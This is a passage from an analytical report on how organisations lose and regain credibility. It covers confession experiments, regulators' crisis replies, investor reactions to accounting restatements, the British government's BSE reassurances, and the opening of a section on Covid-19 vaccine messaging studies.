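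In one experiment, 201 students read about an anti-corruption politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. They learned this either from an oversight committee or from the politician himself. He returned the money in every version. In two further versions, he confessed and also either gave his reasons for going public, such as not wanting to break the public's trust, or described the investigation by which his team had found the donation.

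On a nine-point scale, students rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 when the committee exposed him and 4.75 when he confessed. The rating rose to 5.63 when he gave his reasons for confessing and to 5.73 when he described the investigation. Students also rated how credible and believable he was on a separate scale, which is closer to what this report means by credibility. Confessing raised that score only from 4.34 to 4.90, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

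Across the six experiments combined, confessing reliably improved ratings of trustworthiness, expertise and credibility. The size of the benefit is less certain. The test statistics and approximate group sizes imply a gain of about half a standard deviation (the typical spread of ratings between participants) for trustworthiness and about a third for credibility, but the paper also reports correlations of 0.13 and 0.09, which would normally indicate smaller gains. Trustworthiness improved more than credibility on either measure, so people may admire someone for owning up without becoming equally ready to believe what they say next.

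Pooling one's own experiments makes estimates more precise and gives researchers a reason to report failed experiments, but it doesn't remove bias, as Vosgerau and colleagues (2018) warn in *Don't Trust Internal Meta-Analysis*. If each experiment is slightly biased, perhaps because the researchers chose the more flattering of two ways to analyse it, pooling six of them can make the bias look like a firm result. This project and the Dutch one used different scenarios and still agreed, which is some reassurance that the effect exists, but its size in a real crisis remains much harder to judge.

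### What repairs trust afterwards

Once a failure is public, people will compare what an organisation says with what it does. In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested in the laboratory whether trust recovers after bad conduct alone and after the same conduct accompanied by deception. After bad conduct alone, participants' trust could recover once they had seen a consistent run of trustworthy actions. When deception was involved, trust never fully recovered, even though participants received a promise and an apology and saw the same run of good behaviour.

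The experiment is close to a comparison that historical cases seldom allow, because the harm was the same and only the honesty differed. The result also fits the idea that one dishonest act counts for more than many honest ones. But the deception went beyond keeping quiet, so the result applies most directly to lying. An organisation that selected its facts carefully might escape the lasting penalty if people accepted that it had said nothing false, or suffer all of it if they felt deceived, as they did after the Three Mile Island statement. "Never" also refers only to the length of one laboratory study, which is much shorter than the years over which people judge a ministry or an oil company.

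Schweitzer and colleagues also found that a promise to behave better made trust recover significantly faster, but that earlier deception made the promise less effective. An organisation that has overpromised will want to announce new safeguards after a setback, but the announcement will help less if people think the organisation misled them about the old ones.

The effect of an apology also depends on the kind of failure. The accused tax accountant generally did better by apologising only when the charge was ignorance. Kim and colleagues (2004) argue that this is because an apology lowers trust by confirming guilt but raises it by expressing an intention to do better. People readily believe that someone can learn the tax rules, so after a failure of competence the promise of improvement can outweigh the admission.

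Public bodies face a similar choice when journalists report that they have failed. Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Damage control*, tested this choice on a representative sample of 1,568 Danish adults. Each participant read two news stories about real regulators. In the stories, pesticide on broccoli had poisoned people, hackers had leaked patients' data from an unsecured hospital server, or a bank's faulty computer system had overcharged its customers. Most stories blamed lax regulation, but one version of the finance story blamed overly strict regulation.

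Each story ended in one of six ways. In the control version, nobody asked the regulator for a comment. In the other five, the regulator declined to comment; admitted the problem but said it had acted within acceptable standards; admitted the problem but blamed a lack of resources; accepted responsibility and apologised; or accepted responsibility and said it had assigned more staff. The table combines the two ways of admitting the problem and the two ways of accepting responsibility. Trust is scored from 1 to 7.

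| Failure | Nobody asked | Declined to comment | Admitted the problem | Accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned broccoli | 3.92 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Leaked hospital data | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Finance, too lax | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.58 |
| Finance, too strict | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.35 | 3.59 |

Where regulation had been too lax, accepting responsibility produced reliably more trust than declining to comment. But it produced reliably more trust than the control version, in which the regulator was never asked, only for the hospital data. For the broccoli, trust after declining was 0.47 points lower than after accepting responsibility and 0.36 points lower than in the control version. Some of the apparent benefit of speaking may therefore come from avoiding a visible refusal. Trust was lowest after a refusal in all four rows, as one would expect if people take "no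 comment" as a sign that the regulator has something to hide, but the differences between refusal and the control version were small enough to be chance.

The two most successful replies were claiming to have acted within acceptable standards and announcing extra staff. Each reliably beat refusal in two of the three cases of lax regulation. The researchers had expected accepting responsibility to matter most. Apologies and claims of having too little money did not stand out. When the complaint was that regulation had been too strict, no reply made a reliable difference.

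Claiming to have met acceptable standards is a form of reassurance, and the experiment ended before anyone could check the claim. In the second experiment by Kim and colleagues, which reply worked better depended on whether guilt or innocence was later discovered. A regulator that defends its standards may gain readers' trust at first and then lose it if an inquiry finds that the standards were inadequate. Aleksovska and colleagues also did not measure trust before the stories, so their figures show which reply left people with more trust but not how much trust any reply repaired. Danes trust public authorities more than most people do, and may have been more willing to accept the regulator's account.

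### Should an organisation always disclose first?

Crisis consultants commonly advise organisations to announce bad news before anyone else can. Some evidence from public bodies supports this. Aleksovska and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen, de Vries and Zijlstra in which a regulator reduced the loss of trust by issuing its own press release before the critical newspaper coverage. But the benefit varies with audience and circumstances, sometimes in ways that are hard to reconcile.

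Lee found that self-disclosure worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them, and was less effective when they were. This is a difficulty for a company whose crisis consultants have published books recommending the tactic. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues that explaining one's reasons for confessing increases the benefit, because a politician who explains how much he values the public's trust is obviously trying to win it. The students who read his statement may have accepted it because nobody suggested, as a journalist probably would, that he had written it for effect.

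The evidence on reputation is also mixed. In the Dutch experiments, self-disclosure did not help well-regarded companies, but Lee found that it worked better on people strongly attached to the brand. Both findings could be true, since someone can be fond of a company with a poor public record. But a manager couldn't safely use either to predict how a particular group of customers would react.

Krylova and colleagues (2018), cited by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, found that people consider a confession more credible when the wrongdoing was unlikely to be discovered by anyone else. An organisation therefore gains the most credibility by confessing when it has the least immediate reason to do so. A company that publishes its bad news the evening before a newspaper does may get little credit for speaking first.

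Detail helps, but an organisation often has little of it in the first days. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite experiments by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) in which detailed confessions improved reputations more than vague ones. They also cite interviews in which crisis communication practitioners said they often hold back details early on because the facts may change. An organisation that rushes out a detailed account risks having to correct it, adding a reversal to the original failure. It can instead give useful information without guessing at the cause by describing how it found the problem and what it is still checking.

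Most participants in the self-disclosure experiments were European or North American students. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises from Western and non-Western countries. In each pair, one organisation had announced its own bad news and the other had not. They concluded that the tactic may not work in the same way, or as strongly, everywhere. Six pairs can't show why, because organisations that announce their own bad news may differ from those that don't in many other ways.

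Publication bias probably makes the advice look stronger than it is. The Dutch experiments on the river spill and the insurer averaged fewer than twenty readers per version, so only a large difference could be statistically significant, and published differences from such small studies tend to be exaggerated. The Danish study was large, and its data gave weak or no support to the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. It tested replies to a published failure, not who speaks first, but it shows that confident advice about crisis messages can turn out to have little support in a larger, stricter test.

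The largest gap in this evidence is that nearly all of the experiments compare two ways for bad news to come out, while an organisation deciding whether to confess also has to consider that nobody may ever find out. Suppose it would lose 1 point of credibility by confessing and 2 points if someone else exposed it. If it cares only about its credibility, it should confess when the chance of exposure is above 50% and otherwise keep quiet. If the lasting penalty that Schweitzer and colleagues found after deception raised the loss from exposure to 5 points, the threshold would fall to 20%. These numbers are invented, and estimating real ones would require experiments that include a condition without any bad news.

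Fennis and Stroebe think that whether managers disclose a problem probably depends most on how confident they are of keeping it quiet, and add that such estimates are notoriously unreliable. Managers who underestimate the chance of being found out will conceal more than is in their own interest. But where the chance really is low, the credibility argument for candour is weak, and the case for disclosure has to rest on other grounds, such as the right of the people at risk to know.

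An organisation can also speak first and still hold something back, for example by announcing a fault in one product but not a similar fault in another. Participants in these experiments never learned that a confession had been incomplete, so the experiments measured the benefits of confessions that people believed were complete. Dye's model suggests why a partial confession is risky. Announcing the first fault shows that the organisation has been investigating, so people become surer that it would know about any others. If their confidence that it knows rises from 50% to 90%, their estimate of whatever it leaves unmentioned falls from 0.41 to 0.24.

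## Companies that restated their accounts: credibility measured in share prices

Companies listed on American stock exchanges publish their profits every quarter. Some later issue a restatement, which is a correction of accounts they have already published. They continue to report profits every quarter afterward, so researchers can check whether investors believe the next figure less than they believed the earlier ones.

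Accounting researchers measure a company's credibility after a restatement by how strongly its share price reacts to its later announcements. The fall in the share price on the day of the restatement is a poor measure, since investors who fully believe the corrected figures may still sell because profits are lower than they had thought.

### The earnings response coefficient

Before a company announces its profit, investors expect a certain figure, often based on analysts' forecasts. The earnings surprise is the difference between the reported profit and this expectation. The earnings response coefficient measures how much the share price moves for a given surprise. Researchers commonly express it as the percentage change in the share price for a surprise worth 1% of that price.

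Chen, Cheng and Lo (2014), in *Is the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings Following Restatements Short-Lived?*, estimated the coefficient for companies that made serious restatements. According to Accounting Today's *Companies Lose Credibility for 3 Years after Material Earnings Restatements*, it averaged about 3.3 in the five quarters before the restatement and about 1.45 in the eleven quarters after.

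Suppose such a company's shares cost $50 and it reports a profit of $1.25 a share when investors expected $1.00. The surprise of 25 cents is 0.5% of the share price. Before the restatement, the price would rise by 3.3 × 0.5% = 1.65%, or about 83 cents. Afterwards, it would rise by 1.45 × 0.5% = 0.725%, or about 36 cents. Before the restatement, a surprise of about 11 cents would have produced the same 36-cent rise.

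On these averages, investors still react to the news, but less than half as much. Lo puts it more strongly in *Restatements Sully Future Credibility* (Murphy, 2014), saying that "investors don't react to the news".

A lower coefficient doesn't prove that investors disbelieved the reported profit, because the share price reaction also depends on how long they expect the extra profit to last. The coefficient would fall from 3.3 to 1.45 if investors believed only 44% of the surprise, but it would fall just as far if they believed all of it and expected the extra profit to fade sooner. This is the main objection to the method, and the length of the decline doesn't show which explanation is correct.

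### How long the loss lasts

Wilson (2008), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings*, found that earnings lost information content only temporarily after restatements. The earnings response coefficient followed a U-shaped pattern and was no longer significantly lower after about four quarters. The loss lasted longer when the company had misreported its revenue or when its share price had dropped sharply at the announcement. Wilson concluded that long-term suspicion of restating companies' profits was unwarranted.

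Chen and colleagues disagreed after studying 1,208 restatements from January 1997 to June 2006. They counted 343 as material because the company had used a word such as "fraud" or "irregularity", the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the American stock market regulator) or the Justice Department was investigating, or the company had faced another independent investigation. The coefficient stayed lower for eleven quarters after material restatements, but for only one quarter after the others. The gap after material restatements narrowed over the three years.

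*Is the decline in the information content of earnings following restatements temporary?*, an earlier draft listed under Cheng (2011), traces the disagreement to two choices in the earlier research. The first was to analyse irregularities together with ordinary errors. Material restatements made up 28% of the 1,208 restatements. If the coefficient fell by 56% for those companies and had fully recovered for the rest, the average fall would be only about 16%, which a statistical test could easily miss. The second was to include only companies with data for the quarters immediately before and after the announcement, which cut the sample by about half. This made any real decline harder to detect and may also have removed companies in too much trouble to report on time.

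The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Wilson also found longer losses in what were probably the more serious cases. Wilson later co-wrote *The Timeliness of Restatement Disclosures and Financial Reporting Credibility* (Hirschey, Smith and Wilson, 2015), which studied irregularities and also found long declines.

| Study and type of restatement | Quarters with a lower coefficient |
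|---|---|
| Wilson: restatements in general | about 4 |
| Chen and colleagues: material | 11 |
| Chen and colleagues: other | 1 |
| Hirschey and colleagues: irregularities, short detection period | 6 |
| Hirschey and colleagues: irregularities, long detection period | 11 |

The contrast between irregularities and errors resembles the one Kim and colleagues found between failures of integrity and of competence. But material restatements were also worse news, with share prices falling by an average of 7.2% over the three days after the announcement, compared with 1.8% for the others. The size of the problem may therefore explain part of the difference. The line between fraud and error may also be less sharp than these figures suggest. Eng, Rao and Saudagaran (2012), in *Earnings informativeness after financial statement restatements*, found clear declines lasting several quarters, whether or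 not the case was classified as fraud.

### Disbelief or worse prospects?

Accounting Today reports that investors' weaker reaction to restating companies' announcements came largely from quarters with good news and quarters with large accruals. Accruals are the parts of a profit figure that the company has not yet received or paid in cash, such as unpaid invoices, and managers can manipulate them more easily than cash. Companies have most reason to exaggerate their profits, or most room to do so, in these quarters, which suggests that investors doubted the figures. If investors had only expected profits to be less durable, they should have reacted less to all announcements. However, the weaker reaction to good news could also mean that they expected good news to fade quickly at a troubled company and bad news to persist.

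The evidence on repairing credibility is less decisive. Wilson found no loss of credibility at companies that changed how they supervised their financial reporting. In Chen and colleagues' sample, about 27% of the companies with material restatements dismissed both the chief executive and the finance chief within a year, 30% replaced the head of the board's audit committee and 15% dismissed the outside auditor. Companies that took any of these steps had a lower coefficient for at most four or five quarters. New executives may make the accounts more believable, but they may also run the business better, which would improve its prospects. Companies that act quickly probably also differ from the rest in other ways.

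Hirschey and colleagues measured speed more directly, by counting the days from the end of the misstated period to the announcement. Companies with short detection periods tended to have more independent boards and more analysts following them. Neither the size of the correction nor whether it raised or lowered profits reliably predicted how long detection took, so the prompt companies were not simply those with small errors. Among companies that replaced executives or auditors, those with short detection periods had higher coefficients than those with long ones.

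A long delay can mean either that nobody noticed the error or that someone noticed and kept quiet, so the result can't measure the penalty for concealment. The advantage of speed appeared only after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and several other new rules tightened auditing and company supervision. Before then, the coefficient stayed low for a long time however quickly a company had found the problem. Investors may have given more credit for a prompt correction once they trusted the checks behind it.

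### The cost of false accounts

The coefficient measures how much less investors believe a company, but not how much money the company loses as a result. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimated that cost from the 585 cases of false accounting that the SEC and the Justice Department pursued between 1978 and 2002. They added up the unusual falls in each company's share price on the days when news of its case came out. The 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38% of their market value.

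They then subtracted fines and legal settlements, as economists had done for environmental violations. For false accounts, they also had to subtract the part of the fall that only reversed the earlier overvaluation. In their example, a company has assets of $100 and investors value it at 1.5 times its assets, or $150. Its managers overstate the assets by $10, which raises its value to $165. When the overstatement is revealed, the value returns to $150, and this $15 loss is a correction rather than a penalty. For real companies, they estimated the correction by multiplying the largest annual write-off during the case by the industry's typical ratio of market value to assets.

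| Part of the total loss in share value | All 384 companies | The 194 that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and legal settlements | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Correction of inflated value | 24.5% | 19.1% |
| Remainder, attributed to reputation | 66.6% | 72.9% |

For every dollar by which false accounts had inflated its market value, a company lost that dollar, plus $0.36 in expected legal penalties and $2.71 attributed to damaged reputation. The reputational loss was far larger than the near-zero loss after environmental violations, probably because investors and lenders use a company's accounts to decide whether to give it money, unlike a plant's neighbours.

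The researchers' remainder includes lost credibility, but also managers' time spent on the investigation and the cost of new controls, which a company would have to bear even if everyone still believed it. It also includes any error in the estimated correction. In a check on 47 companies, the reputational share was 47% when the researchers estimated the correction from write-offs and 72% when they used restated profits.

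Worse business prospects could also inflate the share of the loss attributed to reputation. Managers may falsify accounts because the business is already failing, so news of the fraud also reveals the failure. To address this, Karpoff and colleagues counted price falls only on days with news of the case. They also repeated the calculation for companies that survived and found a higher reputational share.

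A company can survive with poorer prospects, however. Suppose the corrected accounts in their example also reveal slower growth than investors had thought, so investors now value the company at 1.2 times its assets. Its value falls from $165 to $120. The method counts $15 of this $45 loss as the correction and the other $30 as reputation, even if investors believe every word of the new accounts. The researchers tested how much the ratio of value to assets mattered by raising it by half. On their totals, reputation still accounts for about 54% of the loss, so the basic finding holds despite a large error in the correction, though the exact share is uncertain.

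They also found that reputational losses made up a larger share of the total at companies with research spending or many intangible assets such as patents. Such companies rely heavily on promises that contracts can't fully spell out, so lost trust should hurt them more. But their value also depends heavily on expected growth, so disappointing prospects would hurt them more too.

The same data allow a rough check on the advice to disclose bad news first. When a company itself revealed an accounting irregularity, its shares fell by an average of 25.5% in one day, compared with 25.2% across all the announcements that set off investigations. Investors therefore showed no visible leniency toward companies that spoke first. The comparison omits companies that the authorities decided not to pursue because they had confessed, and it can't show how far the same company's shares would have fallen if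 someone else had exposed the irregularity.

### Bad news that arrives late

False accounts are closer to lying than to selective disclosure. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for selective disclosure by comparing how share prices react to good and bad news. Suppose managers learn of good news worth $5 a share and let $4 of it leak out early. The announcement will then raise the price by only $1. If they keep bad news worth $5 a share secret until they have to announce it, the price will fall by $5 at once. The researchers found that prices did react more strongly to bad news, and concluded that managers on average delay it.

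If unravelling worked perfectly, investors would treat silence as bad news, and the announcement would surprise them little. But their stronger reaction to bad news is only indirect evidence that managers delay it. In a model by Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2011), managers with a long-term stake in the company disclose only very good and very bad news, and investors still react more strongly to the bad. The asymmetry might therefore come from what investors infer about the company's investments, rather than from managers withholding bad news until it is too large to hide.

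A later paper, *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* (2018), notes that earlier studies conflict, largely because researchers can't see what managers know. It estimates how much bad news a company holds privately from the bets of short sellers, traders who profit when a share price falls. Companies with more of these bets than expected disclosed less bad news. This supports the view that managers withhold bad news, if short sellers do detect what managers know.

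Delay also depends on who gains from it. Ertimur, Sletten and Sunder (2014), in *Large shareholders and disclosure strategies*, studied the end of the lock-up period, when early shareholders are first allowed to sell their shares after a company joins the stock market. Companies delayed disclosures so that these shareholders could sell at better prices, but there was no significant delay when the risk of a lawsuit was high. Fear of legal action can keep an organisation quiet after an accident, but it can also give a company a reason to speak, because investors can sue over silence.

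Companies can also make a restatement hard to notice. The most visible way to announce one is a Form 8-K, a notice to the SEC of an important event. The American Accounting Association's *Transparency in financial restatements becomes less likely* reports that more than three quarters of restating companies chose a less visible method in one two-year period, and links such choices to executive pay that depends on the share price.

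Audit Analytics (2020) found that 79.7% of the 484 restatements in 2019 were revisions, which companies disclose in a regular report without first filing an 8-K. Most of these errors may have been too small to need an announcement. But Audit Analytics' *2020 Financial Restatements A Twenty Year Review* points out another motive for revisions, since under a rule the SEC had proposed, executives could have to return pay after a full restatement but not after a revision.

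### Investors and everyone else

Investors have money at stake, and some check companies' figures for a living. A fund manager who checked as rarely as the participants in the weight-guessing experiments would soon lose clients. A share price can also reflect disbelief when only a few well-informed traders have noticed a problem, whereas a poll changes only when many people have noticed it.

Investors can struggle to interpret a correction. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in 2006 that some researchers thought investors had grown less sensitive to restatements. Others thought investors found it harder to tell whether a restatement came from abusive accounting or from complicated rules or technical adjustments. People who don't read accounts for a living would probably find this harder still, and might mistake an honest error for dishonesty or overlook a serious irregularity.

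The public may also take longer than investors to regain trust, because it gets fewer chances to check what it is told. During the eleven quarters of reduced trust that Chen and colleagues measured, a company published eleven sets of results, which investors could compare with its cash, its auditors' opinions and its competitors' figures. A claim that a plant or a food is safe may face no comparable test for years, so people who stopped believing it would have little new evidence to change their minds.

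## The British government and mad cow disease, 1986 to 2000

British ministers and officials told the public for years that beef was safe, and for most of that time nobody could have proved them wrong. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Diseases of this type take years or decades to produce symptoms, so people could eat infected beef for a long time before any of them fell ill. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), is also fatal and had killed 86 people by February 2001, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of debates in Parliament.

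Cows caught mad cow disease from feed containing meat and bone meal, which manufacturers had long made from the remains of dead animals. Farmers lost more than 170,000 cattle in the epidemic, and the authorities slaughtered many more as a precaution. These figures come from the BSE Inquiry (2000), a public investigation led by the judge Lord Phillips, which spent more than two years establishing what officials had known and what they had told the public.

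### What officials knew

In December 1986, the head pathologist at the government's veterinary laboratory wrote his first note about the new disease and marked it "Confidential". The next year, a government vet prepared a letter about his findings for the *Veterinary Record*, a professional journal. His superior approved the letter but then stopped it, citing "possible effects on exports and the political implications". Vets in the investigation service also had orders not to discuss the disease with universities or research institutes. Hugh Pennington of the University of Aberdeen recounts these events in his review of the inquiry's report for the London Review of Books.

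By 24 February 1988, ministers knew that some civil servants were worried about a link between BSE and human health, but they did not tell the public. Nick Brown, the Labour agriculture minister, gave this date in the debate recorded in Hansard. He had a political reason to be harsh on his Conservative predecessors, but he said he was keeping strictly to the inquiry's findings.

These worries were only suspicions, and the government asked outsiders to examine them. It set up a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. He left out anyone who had worked on this family of diseases, because those researchers disagreed about the cause. In 1989 the working party reported that the risk to humans "appeared remote".

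The government had a sensible reason for thinking that BSE posed little risk to people. The first sick cows had probably eaten the ground-up remains of sheep with scrapie, a related disease, and people had eaten such sheep for at least two hundred years without apparent harm. If BSE was scrapie in cattle, beef should be no more dangerous than mutton. But this depended on the two diseases behaving alike, and scientists did not begin feeding scrapie-infected material to cows, one of the most important tests, until 1997. In 1990 a domestic cat developed what turned out to be BSE, which showed that the disease could infect at least one other species. The inquiry eventually concluded that BSE had probably not come from sheep at all.

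### How the caveats disappeared

The working party had warned that it had little evidence, and that if its assessment was wrong "the implications would be extremely serious". But it did not explain how these doubts affected its recommendations, so readers could take the report as reassurance or as a warning. Officials took it as reassurance. According to a passage of the inquiry's report that Pennington quotes, people were still citing the working party's report in 1996 as if it had shown with scientific certainty that the risk was remote.

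In November 1989 the government banned the cattle organs most likely to carry BSE, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food in case the disease could infect people. Officials who then called beef safe meant that it was safe as long as the ban worked, but the BSE Inquiry found that some of their statements omitted this condition. The public therefore took them to mean both that beef was safe and that people could not catch BSE.

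The difference matters because the danger depended both on whether BSE could infect people and on whether infectious tissue reached their food. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials put the chance that BSE could infect people at 10% and the chance that infectious tissue reached food at 5%. The combined chance is 0.5%, which they might reasonably call remote. If slaughterhouses applied the ban so carelessly that the second chance was really 50%, the combined chance would be 5%, ten times as high. But anyone who believed that BSE could not infect people would put the combined chance at zero and see no point in the ban.

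Some of those people worked in slaughterhouses or enforced the rules. The BSE Inquiry found that the government had not told them about the possible risk to humans either, and that officials applied the precautions less rigorously because of the widespread belief that BSE did not threaten human life. The reassurance may therefore have weakened the controls it depended on. In a small example from schools, officials began to ask in November 1989 whether pupils should still dissect cows' eyes, which are extensions of the brain. Scotland advised against it within three months, but the English education department spent three years drafting its guidance.

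The most famous reassurance carried no conditions. In 1990 John Gummer, then the agriculture minister, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. She refused it because it was too hot. The gesture was clearly meant to show that beef was safe, so Gummer could not plausibly deny that message later, as candidates in the experiments sometimes could when they conveyed confidence through their manner.

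The government did not hide the growing evidence that BSE might behave differently from scrapie, but it never told the public that officials and their advisers had come to see infection in humans as more likely. People who read about the cat, for example, were not told how much it had worried the experts. This is an unusual kind of selective disclosure, because the facts were available and the government withheld only its changed opinion of them.

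Richard Lacey and Stephen Dealler, microbiologists in Leeds, argued in the press that a disease that had crossed into one new species might cross into another. A parliamentary committee disparaged Lacey in 1990. The inquiry later judged some of the two men's conclusions speculative, extreme or wrong, but found that many had proved right and that the publicity had done good. Public health doctors in Wales objected privately to flat statements that beef was safe. A Department of Health official replied that they were challenging colleagues who were "more senior, more experienced in the area".

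### Sincere, but not candid

On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. That day, a recorded message from the Chief Medical Officer, the government's senior doctor, told callers that he would "continue to eat beef". He may well have been right that the risk was now small, since the announcement linked the cases to exposure before the controls came in. But he was asking people to accept another reassurance just as the announcement had discredited the government's earlier one.

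The BSE Inquiry concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". Officials believed that the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. They still took precautions, but according to a passage quoted in The Independent, even many who could see the risk objectively felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen. The inquiry judged that the government's "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When the government announced in March 1996 that BSE had probably spread to humans, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what it said about risk.

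On this account, most of the officials failed in competence because they sincerely misjudged the risk. The public saw a failure of integrity because, according to the inquiry, people thought the government had deliberately misled them. Both views have some basis, since officials can believe what they say and still choose what to say for its calming effect. The inquiry described the object of their approach as "sedation". People deciding whether to believe the next food warning want to know whether the government passes on bad news, so they are unlikely to be reassured that the officials who failed to do so last time were sincere.

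The motive is also in dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* attributed the campaign partly to a wish to protect beef exports, while the inquiry rejected the charge that the agriculture ministry had favoured farmers over consumers. The letter that a senior vet blocked in 1987 shows that exports influenced what the ministry released in the first year. Exports may have mattered less later, when officials mainly feared panic.

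The inquiry criticised scientists and doctors more often than politicians. By Pennington's count, it attributed 38 mistakes to named vets, doctors and scientists, 17 to other civil servants and 4 to ministers. This may have made the damage harder to contain, since a new government brings new ministers but still has to rely on scientific advisers. *The BSE Inquiry* (2001), the Foundation for Science and Technology's summary of a discussion with Lord Phillips and two senior government advisers, records the view that people no longer trusted scientists who said there was "no evidence" of harm.

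### The disease and the messages

Beef sales are a poor measure of how far people believed the government. Someone who stopped buying beef on 21 March 1996 may have lost trust in the government, or may have been acting on its announcement the day before that beef had probably killed people. Sales would have fallen after that announcement even if the government had always been candid. Avoiding beef suggests disbelief only among shoppers who had heard the Chief Medical Officer's reassurance, and some of them may have believed him but thought that even a small risk of a terrible disease was not worth taking.

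Price also makes beef sales harder to interpret. The Foundation for Science and Technology records a remark that when beef first came under suspicion, supermarkets sold off their stocks cheaply because customers decided it was safe enough at a low price. If that is right, a shop could sell as much beef as before to people who were more worried. Sales can also recover because prices fall, controls improve or people stop thinking about the disease, even if people still don't believe the ministry.

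The inquiry's conclusion that confidence was a "casualty" is a well-informed judgement, but it comes without figures for how far trust fell or how long it took to return. Surveys that asked the same question about trust in official food advice before and after March 1996 would be better evidence. Not everyone lost faith. At the 2001 discussion, a participant who had used focus groups reported that a surprising number of people still thought the government would not call something safe if it wasn't.

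Even good surveys could not separate the effects of the disease from those of the messages without a comparison country that had suffered as many deaths after candid warnings. Wales is not a suitable comparison because, although its Chief Medical Officer, Deirdre Hine, had objected to the categorical statements, Welsh shoppers saw the same ministers on the same television news. The best available evidence comes from the BSE Inquiry, which found that the impression that people couldn't catch BSE was "a significant factor" in the feeling of betrayal. The messages therefore probably did harm of their own, but the finding doesn't show how much.

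The effects of the disease and of the reassurances are also hard to separate in principle. If the reassurances led slaughterhouses to apply the offal ban carelessly, some people may have caught the disease as a result. Attributing all the deaths to the disease, and only the remaining anger to the reassurances, would then understate the damage the reassurances did.

### The Food Standards Agency

The Labour government responded by moving food safety to a new body, the Food Standards Agency, which is independent of the agriculture ministry and whose main objective is to protect consumers. The agency holds its board meetings in public and publishes its advice to ministers. The government also opened its scientific advisory committees to more scrutiny, appointed consumer representatives to them and told departments to publish the scientific advice they received.

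These changes address how the caveats were lost. If a working party's doubts are public, journalists are likely to notice when a minister leaves them out. The agency's independence also helps reduce suspicion about its motives, because promoting farming is not part of its job. The inquiry cleared the old ministry of favouring farmers, but shoppers had no way to check this at the time.

Brown told Parliament that the scientific advice behind his decisions would be public, but that advice on policy options would stay confidential. Officials could still publish a cautious scientific paper while privately recommending a campaign to calm people down. The opposition MP Robert Maclennan pointed out that a later minister might not keep Brown's promises and asked for a legal duty of openness. Parliament had passed a Freedom of Information Act in 2000, but its exceptions included disclosures against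 the public interest.

It is much less clear whether trust returned. People at the April 2001 discussion thought the agency's public meetings "seemed to work", but the agency was only about a year old, which is too short a time to judge. The Foundation for Science and Technology also reports social science evidence that openness is necessary but not sufficient for trust. Even if trust did recover, it would be hard to credit openness, because a new party was in power, the controls on beef were stricter and the cattle epidemic had been shrinking for years.

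The government's habits may have changed less than its institutions. In 2001 Britain had an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious illness of livestock. According to Just Food, Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a member of the inquiry, complained that the task force in charge had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations. He feared that the 16-volume report would become a "£26m doorstop". The agency was committed to discussing uncertainty, but it did not always make clear the assumptions behind its advice on the possibility of BSE in sheep.

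### Was reassurance a reasonable gamble?

Officials could argue in their defence that frankness about a remote risk would have ruined farmers for little gain. They knew of no human cases before the mid-1990s, and the comparison with scrapie was scientifically respectable. Most suspected dangers turn out to be small. The doubts about BSE that deserved publicity are easy to identify in hindsight, but in 1989 they were among many doubts about many foods.

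Warnings can also be wrong. By 2001, one participant in the discussion with Lord Phillips thought the government had become too cautious about how many people might still die of vCJD, and expected only a few hundred more deaths. Others replied that nobody understood the disease well enough to rule out a much higher number.

The defence of the government's reassurances is strongest if the only alternative was to alarm the public. To use invented figures, suppose a frightening announcement in 1990 would have cost farmers £500 million, and would have saved £5 billion in lives, compensation and lost trust if BSE turned out to infect people. It would have been worth making only if the chance of infection was above 10%, so officials who honestly thought the risk remote could have decided against it. But they could also have said that beef was probably safe, and that they had banned the riskiest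 organs because they were not certain. If this had cost farmers only £50 million and brought half the benefit, it would have been worth doing at any chance above 2%. The £50 million may be too low, because some shoppers might have heard only "not certain" and stopped buying beef. Researchers have since used vaccine messages to test whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust.

The offal ban was already public, so officials would mainly have had to explain why it existed. Doing so would have given slaughterhouse workers and inspectors a reason to take the ban seriously, a benefit that the defence leaves out. Reassurance also did not spare the farmers in the end. It probably protected their sales for several years, but during those years people kept eating beef under controls that the government had not properly enforced.

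## Covid-19 vaccines: experiments on frank and one-sided messages

In the winter of 2020, health authorities had to recommend new Covid-19 vaccines while they were still learning how well the vaccines worked. A simple, confident message might persuade more people to accept a vaccine straight away, but the authorities would also need people to believe them later about side effects, boosters and the next epidemic. British ministers had faced a similar choice over beef during the mad cow crisis, and researchers cannot test what would have happened if the ministers had been franker. With vaccines, researchers could at least compare the alternatives by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups.

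### Frank, vague and one-sided messages

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested both frankness and vague reassurance. More than 13,000 people took part, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. They read about a hypothetical vaccine, because giving people false details about a real one would have been unethical. Some read frank statements of neutral or favourable facts, and others frank statements of drawbacks. In examples from *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, a frank message might describe the vaccine as less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine, while a vague one called it "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable".

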